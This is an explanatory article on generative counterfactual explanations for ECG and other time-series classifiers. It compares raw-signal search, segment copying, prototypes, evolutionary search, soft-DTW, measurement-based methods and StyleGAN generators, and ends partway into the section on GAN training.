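# Generative counterfactual explanations for ECG and other time-series classifiers

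## ECG models and what a counterfactual explanation adds

A counterfactual explanation is a version of a model's input, changed so that the model produces a chosen output. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the explanation might be the same application with a higher income, which the model would approve. For a model that classifies electrocardiograms (ECGs), the explanation is the patient's own recording, altered until the model classifies it differently. A cardiologist can overlay the two traces and see which changes in the waveform led to the new classification.

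The same idea applies to other time series, such as brain recordings, engine sensor readings or share prices. ECGs are a good test case because doctors have spent more than a century learning how particular diseases change the trace, and can check a counterfactual against that knowledge.

### Reading an ECG

Heart muscle contracts when a wave of electrical activity passes through it, and an ECG records that activity from the skin. The Dutch physician Willem Einthoven introduced the technique in 1902, according to StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work. A standard recording lasts ten seconds and uses ten electrodes. The machine derives twelve signals, called leads, from the electrode voltages. Each lead shows the same electrical activity from a different direction. *Electrocardiography* (Cascino and Shea, 2026) describes six leads in a vertical plane (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) and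 six in a horizontal plane (V1 to V6).

The leads contain much of the same information. The six limb leads come from three electrodes, on the two arms and the left leg, so any two of these leads determine the other four. For example, lead III equals lead II minus lead I. An edited ECG that broke this rule could not have come from a correctly working machine, even if each lead looked natural by itself.

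Every normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of deflections on an ECG. The P wave is a small bump that appears as the atria (the upper chambers) activate. The QRS complex is a tall, narrow spike that follows as the activity spreads through the ventricles, the main pumping chambers. The T wave, broader and rounder than the QRS complex, appears while the ventricles recover. Clinicians also measure the PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and the RR interval, from one QRS complex to the next. A series of RR intervals describes the rhythm.

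A computer stores an ECG recording as a grid of numbers. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) reports that ten-second, 12-lead recordings remain the most common input for models that learn from labelled ECGs. Developers commonly resample these recordings to 200 or 250 Hz. At 250 Hz there is one voltage every 4 milliseconds (ms), so each lead has 2,500 numbers and the whole recording, written x, has 12 × 2,500 = 30,000. A normal QRS complex takes up 15 to 25 samples in each lead.

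Work on ECG counterfactuals often uses two conditions because their signs are well known. In atrial fibrillation, the atria fire rapidly and without coordination, so no distinct P wave forms. Only some of the impulses reach the ventricles, at unpredictable moments, so the RR intervals vary without any pattern. The 2020 European guideline, which *Real-world validation of smartphone-based photoplethysmography for rate and rhythm monitoring* quotes, also lists irregular atrial activity, so a trace with its P waves replaced by a flat line would be an incomplete imitation.

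High blood potassium (hyperkalemia) slows the spread of the heart's electrical signal. According to the Merck Manuals, ECG changes are often visible above 5.5 mmol/L, starting with a longer PR interval and tall, peaked T waves. Above 6.5 mmol/L, the QRS complex widens and the P wave disappears. The usual values in the table come from StatPearls, with amplitudes and RR intervals calculated from its figures for ECG grid paper and heart rate.

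| Feature | What it records | Usual adult value | Atrial fibrillation | High potassium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P wave | Activation of the atria | Up to 120 ms wide, 0.25 mV high | Absent | Disappears at high levels |
| PR interval | Delay from atria to ventricles | 120–200 ms | No P wave to measure from | Longer |
| QRS complex | Activation of the ventricles | 60–100 ms wide | Usually narrow | Wide |
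| T wave | Recovery of the ventricles | Smooth and rounded | No typical change | Tall and peaked |
| RR interval | Time from beat to beat | About 600–1,000 ms, fairly even | Irregular, without pattern | Arrhythmias at high levels |

### What an ECG model does, and what a saliency map shows

An ECG model is a trained function f that takes the grid x and returns an output f(x). A classifier returns a probability for each diagnosis, while a regression model returns a quantity, such as blood potassium concentration. Most current models are neural networks that learn from many recordings with known answers, without programmed rules about features such as P waves. In *ExECG*, for instance, Jang and Jo (2026) trained a convolutional network to detect atrial fibrillation from 10-second, 12-lead recordings at 250 Hz, using two public collections, PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV.

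Such a network may well have learned the textbook signs, but it may also have learned something else that correlates with the diagnosis in the training data, such as an artifact of one hospital's equipment. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review of the field, notes that doctors hesitate to act on a prediction when they cannot tell which it relies on. The problem is worse for findings or outcomes that doctors do not traditionally identify from an ECG, such as a weakly pumping heart or the risk of death, because there are fewer textbook signs to compare with.

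Researchers have mostly answered with saliency maps, heatmaps of the parts of an input that most influence a model's output. The simplest method computes a derivative for each of the 30,000 voltages in x, which measures how fast the output would change if that voltage alone rose slightly. It then colours the trace by the size of each derivative, so the brightest stretches are where small changes have the most effect.

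A saliency map gives a location and little else. In *Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework*, Jang, Jo and colleagues (2024) present a map that highlights the T wave, and point out that it doesn't show whether widening, narrowing, flattening or inverting the wave would affect the output. Plotting the sign of each derivative as well as its size would be of limited help, because a derivative describes a tiny change to one sample with the other 29,999 held fixed, whereas widening a T wave requires coordinated changes to dozens of samples in several leads. Rhythm is even harder to show on a map, because the irregularity of atrial fibrillation lies in the spacing of the beats rather than at any single place on the trace.

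Maps made by different methods can also disagree. Jang and Jo applied six methods to the same recording and atrial fibrillation model. Four marked the region of the P wave, where a cardiologist would look, but Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++ marked other parts of the signal. Jang and Jo take the agreement of the four as a sign that the classifier uses the P wave. That is a reasonable guess from one example, but the four methods are not independent. SmoothGrad averages plain saliency maps over noisy copies of the input, and Guided Grad-CAM is computed partly from Grad-CAM.

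### The counterfactual as a search

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different about an input for the model's output to change, rather than where in the input the model found its evidence. The standard formulation comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter et al., 2017), which addresses explanations for people subject to automated decisions. In this formulation, an explanation states that the score was p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have been p′ if those variables had had other specified values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the values change as little as possible.

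As mathematics this is a search. Take the original input x, the model f with its weights fixed, and a target output y′. Then look for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is the prediction loss, which is zero when the model's output equals the target y′. The function d measures the distance between the counterfactual and the original, and λ sets the weight of the prediction loss relative to that distance. Maximizing over λ would require the output to equal y′ exactly, since any remaining error could be multiplied without limit. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, raise λ, and solve again until the output is close enough to y′. Many later papers put the weight on the distance instead. For any fixed λ this gives the same trade-off, because it amounts to dividing the whole expression by λ.

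Neural networks are differentiable, so the search can use the same gradient methods that trained the network, adjusting the input instead of the weights. Because the search may stop at a local optimum, Wachter and colleagues run it several times from random starting values and keep the best result. They suggest that the other results can serve as alternative explanations, so one recording can have many counterfactuals.

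The choice of d matters because it can produce unrealistic counterfactuals. One of their examples is a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades, on a scale where 0 is average, from their earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score and race. For a student with a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a predicted result of −0.57, they asked what would raise the prediction to 0. With plain squared distance and race held at its original value, the answer was a grade average of 8.4, which no student has. Squared distance favours small changes in raw units, and grades span a much smaller numerical range than exam scores, so the search changed the grade.

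Their remedy is to add up absolute differences, each divided by how much that variable usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of variable k, its typical distance from its median across the dataset. Minimizing a sum of absolute differences also tends to leave most variables unchanged. For the same student, the search now left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9, a result that is easy to state.

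That remedy does not work as well for an ECG. "Grade average" means the same thing for every student, but sample 1,000 falls on a T wave in one recording and on the flat stretch between beats in another, so its typical variation across a dataset does not describe any particular feature of the heart. Changing one sample alone also makes little sense. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026), a survey of counterfactual methods for time series, gives an ECG with an abrupt peak as its example of an unconvincing result.

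### Four criteria that pull against each other

Writers on the subject judge counterfactuals by several properties, of which four come up nearly everywhere:

- Validity is whether the counterfactual reaches the target output. It depends on where the target lies. An atrial fibrillation probability of 0.77 is valid if the target is "above 0.5" and invalid if it is "above 0.9".
- Proximity is how close the counterfactual stays to the original, by whatever distance the method uses.
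- Sparsity is how few time points, segments or channels change.
- Plausibility is whether the counterfactual could be a real signal of its kind, in this case a recording from an actual heart.

The objective of Wachter and colleagues has terms for validity and proximity, and its choice of distance gives some sparsity, but it has no term for plausibility. How to measure each property needs a long discussion, but the conflict between them is visible in a single case.

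For a ten-second ECG recording in normal rhythm, the closest counterfactual that a model would classify as atrial fibrillation may differ from the original only by a faint pattern of voltage spread over nearly every sample. This counterfactual is valid, but the change is too small to see, so it shows a cardiologist nothing. Computer-vision researchers call such changes adversarial perturbations, and Wachter and colleagues observe that finding one is the same problem as finding a counterfactual, given a suitable distance measure.

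A more readable answer flattens the twelve P waves. That alters about 30 samples per beat, or 360 of the 2,500 time points, so it is fairly sparse and still close, and it may be enough to change the model's output. It is not a picture of atrial fibrillation, though, because the beats still arrive like clockwork. (A regular rhythm without visible P waves does occur, for instance when the heartbeat starts at the junction between atria and ventricles, but that is a different disorder.)

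To make a recording look like atrial fibrillation, a counterfactual has to change the timing of the beats, which worsens both proximity and sparsity. If one QRS complex shifts by 100 ms (25 samples), a sample-by-sample distance counts the change twice, once for the spike missing from the old position and once for the spike in the new one. Once the whole rhythm is irregular, most of the recording differs from the original, so the distance is very large even though a cardiologist would describe the difference in half a sentence. A small d is therefore a poor guide to a good explanation for rhythm disorders, and a method that requires one will tend to find P-wave changes and miss rhythm changes that the model may respond to just as strongly.

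Giving up some proximity does not guarantee plausibility either. Jang and Jo present a counterfactual that raises the model's atrial fibrillation probability from 0.0005 to 0.7712. It has the weaker P waves and irregular RR intervals expected in atrial fibrillation, but also extra peak-to-peak variability that they cannot attribute directly to the condition. They concede that this complicates the interpretation. Readers must decide whether the model responds to that variability or whether it is incidental.

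### Explaining the model and explaining the disease

A counterfactual explanation supports only the claim that a change to the input would alter the model's output. A convincing picture makes it easy to confuse this with the claim that a change in the patient would alter the disease. Wachter and colleagues state that their counterfactuals describe what the decision-maker believes, which need not match reality, and that giving them requires no knowledge of causal relationships. Their example is a person who trusts others for being Capricorns. This person would stop trusting someone on learning that their birthday fell under another sign, but that isn't evidence that Capricorns are trustworthy.

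Potassium in the blood acts on the heart and so changes the T wave. If a counterfactual with a taller T wave makes a model predict a higher potassium concentration, the model evidently responds to the height of the T wave, or to something that changed along with it. But editing the T wave in a recording does not change the potassium in the patient's blood. ECGs also differ from the loan example in whether a counterfactual can serve as advice. Schlegel and Seidl note that people often use counterfactuals as advice on what to do differently. This makes some sense when the input is an applicant's income, but a patient cannot decide to have a flatter T wave.

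Even the association between sign and disease can be weaker than a textbook table suggests. *Association of hyperkalaemia with electrocardiographic changes at a tertiary centre*, a study from South Africa, found ECG changes in about half of its patients with high potassium, and cites earlier studies with figures between 46% and 75%. T-wave height did not detectably correlate with the potassium level (r = 0.065, p = 0.23), while the PR interval and QRS duration correlated weakly with it (r = 0.171 and 0.181). All these patients already had high potassium, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation, so the result does not rule out a tall T wave as a sign of high potassium. But Cascino and Shea list other causes of tall T waves, including low calcium and a thickened left ventricle. A model that relied heavily on T-wave height could therefore be wrong about many patients even though its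 counterfactuals would look like the textbook.

A medically absurd counterfactual can still be a good explanation. If a model's output depends on electrical interference from the mains, a counterfactual that adds interference accurately shows a flaw in the model, and finding such flaws is one of the main reasons to want explanations.

Wachter and colleagues point out that if a counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but leaving race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual exposes only some of the dependencies. Similarly, a counterfactual ECG with an unchanged QRS complex does not show that the model ignores the QRS complex. The search may have reached the target with a smaller change elsewhere in the signal.

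### Generators and latent codes

Since the objective has no term for plausibility, many methods get it by restricting the search. They use a generator G, a network trained on real recordings to turn a short list of numbers, the latent code w, into a whole signal G(w). They then search for a code whose signal gives the target output, instead of adjusting 30,000 voltages directly. Jang, Song and Jo (2025) use a StyleGAN2 generator in *CoFE* and argue that the resulting ECG stays plausible because the search never leaves the generator's latent space. This holds only if the generator produces realistic ECGs from the codes the search reaches.

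## Deciding whether a generator is needed

Training a generator takes a large collection of recordings and a lot of computing, so it makes sense to first consider methods that don't use one. The most direct is to run Wachter and colleagues' search on the recording itself, using gradient descent to adjust all 30,000 voltages until the model's output reaches the target. With an ECG, this can easily produce a trace that looks the same as the original.

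### Why editing the raw signal fails

A linear model is enough to show the cause. Suppose a classifier multiplies each voltage xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the total z, the logit, into a probability p:

z = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ,  p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose also that the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01 per mV. A single voltage then hardly matters, since raising it by a whole millivolt changes the logit by about 0.01. Now move every voltage by just 0.01 mV, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. All 30,000 changes push the logit in the same direction, so they add up:

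Δz = Σᵢ |wᵢ| × 0.01 = 30,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 3

If the model gave the original recording a 0.05 probability of atrial fibrillation, its logit was −2.94. Adding 3 raises the logit to 0.06, a probability of about 0.51. Standard ECG paper shows 1 mV as 10 mm, so the 0.01 mV change has moved the trace by a tenth of a millimetre, less than the thickness of the printed line.

The effect depends on the number of inputs. With 30 inputs and the same weights, the same shift would change the logit by only 0.003. ECG networks are nonlinear, but for small input changes they are approximately linear, with the gradient in place of the weights. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* notes that linear models are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

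Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, produced the effect in a real ECG network, which had 13 layers and sorted single-lead recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. They began with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly moves every sample a small fixed step in the direction that worsens the classification, while keeping each sample within a set distance of its original value. Because the steps are all the same size, the altered traces contained small square waves. Two specialists who compared altered and original recordings identified the altered ones 95% of the time.

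Han and colleagues then smoothed the changes by averaging the change at each sample with those at neighbouring samples, over windows of 5 to 19 samples. They optimized the changes to alter the network's diagnosis even after this averaging, which succeeded for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. The specialists identified these altered recordings only 62% of the time, and on average they judged that 246.5 of 250 pairs belonged to the same diagnostic class. Such changes are also easy to find. When the team added random noise to one altered recording, smoothed the result and repeated this 1,000 times, the network misclassified all 1,000 versions.

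*ECGadv* (2019) describes a similar attack. Three cardiologists gave every altered ECG the same annotation as its original and attributed the faint differences to instrument noise. Most of the changes lay in the valleys between waves, whereas the cardiologists based their annotations on the intervals between peaks.

These recordings do reveal that faint patterns can change the model's output. As explanations they are useless, because a cardiologist cannot see what changed.

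### What a plausible ECG has to satisfy

An edited 12-lead recording has to meet at least four conditions before it could pass for a real one:

- **The leads agree.** Besides III = II − I, the limb leads satisfy aVR = −(I + II)/2, aVL = I − II/2 and aVF = II − I/2 at every instant. Only eight of the twelve leads can vary freely, so only 20,000 of the 30,000 numbers can.
- **The waves come in order.** In a normal beat the P wave, QRS complex and T wave also have to be separated by intervals that a heart can produce.
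- **The beats have coherent timing.** A QRS complex occurs at the same time in all twelve leads. If it moves, its T wave has to move with it.
- **The voltage is continuous.** Even the steep sides of a QRS complex take several samples at 250 Hz, so a sudden step in the middle of a T wave suggests a fault or an edit.

The change in the linear example could easily break the first condition. If it raised leads I and III by 0.01 mV at some instant and lowered lead II by 0.01 mV, II − I would fall by 0.02 mV while III rose by 0.01 mV. That condition is the easiest to enforce, because a program can edit eight leads and calculate the other four. No comparable formula exists for the order of the waves or the timing of the beats, and both depend on the diagnosis. For example, an ECG should show P waves in a normal rhythm but not in atrial fibrillation.

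Adding a penalty to the search, such as one that favours sparse changes, can still produce an unrealistic counterfactual. Suppose the logit in the linear model has to rise by 3. The change with the smallest sum of squares is δᵢ = 3wᵢ / Σⱼwⱼ², which spreads faint noise over the whole recording. The change with the smallest sum of absolute values alters only the voltage with the largest weight. If that weight were 0.1 per mV, ten times the average, the counterfactual would be the original recording plus a single 30 mV spike, many times the height of a QRS complex.

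Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, applied the Wachter objective, which measures change as a sum of absolute differences, to a network that separates normal heartbeats from heart attacks. The counterfactuals contained erratic spikes at scattered positions. Their total change was small, but their largest change at any one point was bigger than the largest difference between the original and a real heartbeat of the other class. The search used the Nelder–Mead method, which needs no gradients, so the objective, and not only gradient descent, must contribute to such spikes.

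A smoothness penalty removes the spikes but enforces only the fourth condition. Han and colleagues' altered recordings were smooth but still useless as explanations. Even with both penalties, the search could add a gentle bump to lead III without changing leads I and II, which would break the lead equations. A strong sparsity penalty also discourages any change of rhythm.

### The case for a generator trained on ECGs

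A generator learns these conditions from examples. Every valid recording in its training set has consistent leads, ordered waves and coherent timing, so a well-trained generator nearly always produces signals that have them too. Because it learns the lead equations only approximately, calculating four leads from the other eight is still a sensible precaution.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, make the same case for photographs. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains about 200,000 numbers, and changing them blindly is unlikely to produce anything meaningful. They do not expect a sparsity penalty to help, since it would prevent simple global changes such as different lighting. They therefore apply the gradient steps to the latent code rather than to the pixels.

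A counterfactual search can use any generator whose latent space represents the data accurately, but this requirement is demanding for ECGs. A generator trained on brain recordings would produce something like a brain recording from any latent code. A generator trained on ECGs can also be unsuitable. If its training set contains only single heartbeats, it cannot change the rhythm, and if the set contains only one lead, it cannot keep twelve leads consistent. If hardly any of the patients had high potassium, there may be no latent code for a tall, peaked T wave. The search would then fail, or reach the target prediction by changing some other feature. This argument is based on how generators work, not on an experiment with mismatched ECG generators.

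One objection to using a generator is that its patterns have no source that anyone can check. Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025), in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, prefer to build counterfactuals from real patients' recordings because a generator may produce plausible-looking patterns that nobody has verified. The concern is fair, since a signal can look like an ECG without being one. However, their method joins pieces of two patients' recordings, and nobody has recorded the resulting signal from a patient either.

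Li, Sencan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *UniCoMTE*, without testing it, that an existing generative method for ECGs may not extend readily to other diagnoses or models. The doubt is more serious for diagnoses, because a generator trained without the ECG model can serve many models, but whether it can handle another diagnosis depends on its training recordings.

A generator can also change the classifier's output before the search begins. In one of Goldwasser and Hooker's examples, a classifier mistook a handwritten 6 for a 0 and assigned only 0.15 probability to 6. That probability rose to 0.27 for the generator's reconstruction and 0.70 for the finished counterfactual, so about a fifth of the rise came from imperfect copying. A fair evaluation compares the counterfactual with both the original and the reconstruction.

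Finally, a generator hides some of the classifier's faults. If the classifier responds to mains interference and the generator never produces any, searching the latent space will not reveal the problem, but editing the raw signal might. Raw-signal edits make poor explanations, but they are still useful for testing how easily small disturbances can mislead the classifier.

### Copying segments from real recordings

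The main alternative to a generator is to take the new waveform from a real recording that the model assigns to the target class. Native Guide, the method of Delaney and colleagues, does this in a few steps:

1. Find the training example of the other class that lies closest to the original.
2. Use a saliency map to locate the continuous stretch that matters most to the classifier.
3. Copy that stretch from the example into the original.
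4. If the predicted class has not changed, lengthen the stretch and try again.

In the worst case the stretch grows until the counterfactual is simply the other example.

Delaney and colleagues tested Native Guide on five small datasets, including ECG200, which has 100 heartbeats for training and 100 for testing. They measured plausibility with four outlier detectors, which flag signals unlike the training data. For ECG200, the detectors flagged 22% to 50% of the counterfactuals from the Wachter objective and 2% to 26% of those from Native Guide. The size of the advantage depended heavily on the detector, and with Isolation Forest there was almost no difference (28% against 26%).

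A real heartbeat is plausible, but a splice of two can have a step at the join or a combination of waves that never occurs in one patient. Using a real example therefore doesn't guarantee a plausible counterfactual, although Delaney and colleagues argue that it does. Their test on ECG200 was also easy, because each series is a single heartbeat of 96 samples, already cut out of its recording. In a ten-second recording, the third second may start with a T wave in one patient and a P wave in another, so copying by position can replace a P wave with a T wave.

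Native Guide is better suited to signals in which each position has a fixed meaning. In one of the other datasets, which contains spectra of Arabica and Robusta coffee, position along the curve corresponds to wavelength. Native Guide changed a single stretch that reflects caffeine content, which differs between the two beans. A spectrum has no rhythm to preserve, so a generator would add little.

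CoMTE extends the idea to signals with several channels by searching for a small set of channels to copy from a similar example of the target class. Schlegel and Seidl note that this identifies which channels matter but can miss finer patterns within them. In an ECG, copying channels also breaks the equations that relate the leads, because another patient's lead III will not equal this patient's II − I.

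UniCoMTE, from Li and colleagues, copies shorter pieces, each a stretch of one lead. It retrieves similar, correctly classified recordings of the target class and tries random combinations of pieces, keeping those that improve the result. If this fails, it tests pieces one at a time and adds them until the classification changes. The team applied it to a network that detects six abnormalities in 12-lead ECGs. For 149 recordings the network had classified as abnormal, changing the result to normal took 2.93 pieces on average, and most recordings needed two.

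Li and colleagues also ran one of the larger clinical evaluations in this literature. Seven clinicians looked at abnormal ECGs overlaid with the counterfactuals and rated from 1 to 5 how much each explanation made the diagnostic criteria more apparent. The paper gives the number of recordings as 47 in one passage and implies 60 in another. The mean rating was 3.69, where 4 meant "helpful". Right bundle branch block, a conduction delay that widens the QRS complex, scored highest at 4.04. Sinus bradycardia, a normal rhythm that is too slow, scored lowest at 3.11.

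The score was low because some counterfactuals left the original abnormality in place or introduced new faults. In two of the bradycardia cases that clinicians found misleading, the network classified the counterfactual as normal although its heart rate was still about 50 beats per minute, as in the original. Li and colleagues attribute failures of this kind mainly to inconsistent labels, but the method itself makes them likely, since copying a few pieces into a ten-second recording can hardly raise its heart rate. In another case, correcting the QRS complex disrupted the PR interval and introduced a different conduction disorder. Some counterfactuals contained flat stretches copied from faulty recordings, even though the team had removed 821 such recordings beforehand.

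The ratings are limited evidence. The question was about diagnostic criteria, so a high score means that the counterfactual agreed with what clinicians already knew, and a model with an unusual but real dependence would score badly. The acknowledgements also list one of the paper's authors among the participating clinicians. The individual failures are still informative, whatever the average rating, because they occurred where the four conditions would lead us to expect them, in the timing of beats and the intervals between waves.

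### Aligning the borrowed recording first

Mozolewski and colleagues handle the problem of position by aligning the heartbeats before they copy anything. Their preparation starts with SHAP, which estimates how much each voltage contributed to the model's output. For the voltages with the top tenth of scores, they find the range over which each can vary without changing the prediction. These ranges are the "rules" that help them group similar recordings within each diagnosis. The most central recording in each group becomes a prototype, giving 27 prototypes for five diagnostic classes.

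To explain a new ECG, the program takes the closest prototype of the target class and stretches or compresses each interval between beats until the prototype's R peaks (the tips of the QRS complexes) line up with the patient's. It then replaces parts of the patient's recording with the matching parts of the prototype, but only where the two differ most, giving extra weight to the area around each R peak. It starts by replacing about 10% of the signal and replaces more until the classification changes.

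On 963 recordings from PTB-XL, every counterfactual reached its target without alignment, but the method replaced 80% of the signal. With alignment it replaced 78%, and only 81.3% of counterfactuals reached their target. Counterfactuals that keep only about a fifth of the patient's recording are not sparse, and a cardiologist would still have to work out which of the many differences mattered.

Validity also varied widely between diagnoses, at 98.9% for heart attacks and 13.2% for hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Mozolewski and colleagues point to a shortage of examples, because only 23 hypertrophy recordings had a single diagnosis and were correctly classified. A shortage cannot be the whole explanation, since normal ECGs had 377 eligible recordings and reached only 68.1%.

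Three clinicians reviewed the explanations in interviews. They preferred one counterfactual at a time, with the important regions highlighted. They were concerned when the change from normal to heart attack altered chest leads in a way that did not match where heart attacks occur. Three interviews without a standardized protocol can uncover such problems but cannot establish how often the explanations help.

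Aligning the prototype with the patient's beats also removes any difference in rhythm before the comparison starts. Mozolewski and colleagues accept that the method is unsuitable for atrial fibrillation in its present form.

### Searching with real recordings as a guide

Other methods also search freely but use the training data to guide the search. Evolutionary methods start with a population of candidate counterfactuals, alter and recombine them at random, and keep the best for the next round. They can keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on all criteria at once, rather than reducing the criteria to one score. The reader can then choose between, say, a small change and a more plausible one.

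Multi-SpaCE, a method of this kind for signals with several channels, restricts the changes to a few continuous segments. Refoyo, Calderon and Luengo (2026) used it in *Counterfactual Explanations for Myocardial Infarction Classification from ECG Signals* to explain a network that distinguishes healthy people from patients with heart attacks with 95.4% accuracy. All the counterfactuals reached the other class, with a mean probability of 0.84, and the changes were typically in three to five places.

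These results are preliminary and include no ratings from cardiologists. The mean plausibility score was 0.62 on a normalized scale, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so some counterfactuals scored much lower. The score came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds signals and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. A method that needs no generator may therefore still depend on a second trained network to score its results. Evolutionary search is also slow. Schlegel and Seidl point out that each generation requires many evaluations of the model, which takes a lot of computation for long recordings with many channels.

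Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba (2026), in *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations*, return to gradient descent on the raw signal and add the missing plausibility term. Their objective has four parts:

L = L_prox + L_sparse + λ(L_valid + L_DTW)

The first two are the average squared and absolute changes to the signal. L_valid is zero once the target class reaches a chosen probability. L_DTW is the average distance between the counterfactual and its nearest neighbours in the target class (ten by default). Lowering this term pulls the counterfactual towards the shape of real examples.

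The distance is a version of dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches or compresses two signals in time to find the alignment with the lowest total difference. Ordinary DTW takes the minimum over all alignments, and its gradient is undefined where two alignments tie. Soft-DTW replaces the minimum of the alignment costs a₁, …, aₙ with

−γ log Σᵢ exp(−aᵢ/γ)

which is smooth and approaches the true minimum as γ approaches zero.

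Kostrzewa and colleagues compared their method with two others on eight datasets. On TwoLeadECG, whose series are 82 samples long, all of their counterfactuals were valid, compared with 97% for M-CELS, which uses a learned saliency map to guide copying from a neighbour, and 23% for Glacier, which they ran as an autoencoder-based baseline. Their counterfactuals also had the lowest average DTW distance to real examples, at 0.016, compared with 0.302 for M-CELS and 0.064 for Glacier. However, they changed the original series more, with a total absolute change of 1.45, about six times that of M-CELS and three times that of Glacier.

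The DTW comparison favours their method because it scores plausibility with almost the same distance the method minimizes, as they acknowledge. An independent outlier detector showed a smaller difference between the methods, accepting all of their counterfactuals, all of Glacier's, and 88% of M-CELS's.

Applying soft-DTW to full ECGs would raise two further problems. Computing time grows with the square of the signal's length, so comparing two series of 2,500 samples takes about 930 times as much work as comparing two of 82, and the search has to make this comparison for every neighbour at every step. More importantly, DTW disregards timing differences by design. It can match an irregular rhythm to a regular one by stretching the flat parts between beats, so a small distance does not show that the beats arrive at plausible times.

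### Changing measurements instead of voltages

Another solution is to edit the measurements cardiologists use to describe an ECG, such as the height of the R wave or the length of the PR interval, instead of the waveform. The counterfactual is then a list of changes to these measurements. In *Interpretable ECG Analysis for Myocardial Infarction Detection through Counterfactuals*, Tanyel, Atmaca and colleagues (2024) extracted 194 measurements from each heartbeat and trained XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, to distinguish normal ECGs from those showing a heart attack. The model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity) of 86.6% with the 20 most useful measurements and 88.5% with 97.

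A program called DiCE then searched for several sets of altered measurements that would change the classification. The team marked the affected waves on the patient's own ECG, with more emphasis on those whose measurements DiCE changed more often. Because the trace is unchanged, the result cannot contain an impossible waveform.

Two cardiologists scored 51 of these reports. They found 31 acceptable, rated 15 low quality, and excluded five, four of them because of extra heartbeats from the ventricles. Errors in locating the peaks caused many of the poor reports. A measurement-based method therefore works least well on noisy or irregular recordings, which are often the ones that most need explaining.

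Measurements can also contradict one another. The 20 measurements that Tanyel and colleagues selected include the height of the S wave in lead V1, the height of the T wave in V1, and the difference between the two. If a search changes only the first, no heartbeat could have the resulting values. The search needs constraints that link such measurements, just as an edited waveform must satisfy the lead equations.

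The biggest limitation is that these counterfactuals explain only the XGBoost model and may not hold for a neural network that reads the raw waveform, even if both models give the same diagnoses. If a hospital has yet to choose a model, and one based on measurements is accurate enough, this approach may be the simplest way to get readable explanations, but it does not help explain a network already in use.

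### Which method to choose

The table compares the methods on the points that usually decide the matter.

| Method | Can it change the rhythm? | Does it give a gradual series? | Main requirement or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied segments | Only by replacing most of the recording | No | Good examples of the target class |
| Aligned prototypes | No | No | About 89 hours of preparation for some 950 recordings, then under a second each |
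| Evolutionary search | Difficult with a few short segments | No, but it can offer several alternatives | Many evaluations of the model |
| Soft-DTW | Possibly, with little control over timing | Yes, but the steps may be implausible | Time grows with the square of signal length |
| Changed measurements | Only as altered intervals | Yes, one measurement at a time | Accurate peak detection and a model based on measurements |
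| ECG generator | Yes, if it learned from such rhythms | Yes | A large training set, and training time unless a suitable generator already exists |

With a few hundred recordings, copying segments is the realistic option, since it needs only one good neighbour for each explanation. A generator needs far more recordings, but not all of them need diagnoses, because it can learn what ECGs look like from unlabelled ones. Rare diseases remain a problem for both approaches, because there are few examples to copy or learn from.

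Whether a generator is needed depends as much on the kind of change as on the amount of data. A copied and aligned segment may be enough to test whether a model uses the shape of the QRS complex or the T wave. For atrial fibrillation or an abnormal heart rate, the counterfactual has to move whole beats in all the leads together, and a generator trained on complete recordings is the most natural of these methods for that.

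Some questions call for a series of ECGs, for example to show how a trace changes as the predicted potassium level rises from 4 to 7 mmol/L. Copied segments cannot provide this series, and averaging recordings does not solve the problem. If the QRS complexes in two recordings lie 100 ms apart, their average has two spikes of half the height, not one spike halfway between them. With a generator, the search moves through the latent space in small steps, and each step gives a complete signal. Goldwasser and Hooker display these intermediate stages for images, so a viewer can watch one digit turn into another.

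Whether a generator saves computing time depends on how many explanations are needed. DiCE took an average of 18 seconds to about two minutes per heartbeat, depending on the number of measurements and the direction of the change, which is acceptable for a few patients but slow for thousands. Training a generator takes a lot of computation, but it is done only once, and the same generator can then be used for many recordings and often several models. Training one is hard to justify for a single local question about a small collection. Native Guide or UniCoMTE is a reasonable first attempt there, provided that someone checks the joins, the lead equations and the intervals before showing the result to a clinician.

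## Training a StyleGAN to produce ECGs

CoFE's generator is a StyleGAN2, a network that NVIDIA researchers designed to produce photographs, especially of faces. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), meaning it learns alongside a second network that classifies examples as real or generated.

### Adversarial training

The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into a signal. The second network, the discriminator D, takes a signal and returns the probability that it is real. In *CoFE*, Jang and colleagues give the standard GAN objective:

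min over G, max over D:  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x̃))]

Here x is a real ECG, x̃ is an ECG generated from a random z, and E is the average over many examples. The discriminator raises the total by giving real ECGs values near 1 and generated ones values near 0. The generator affects only the second term and lowers it by producing ECGs that the discriminator rates as real.

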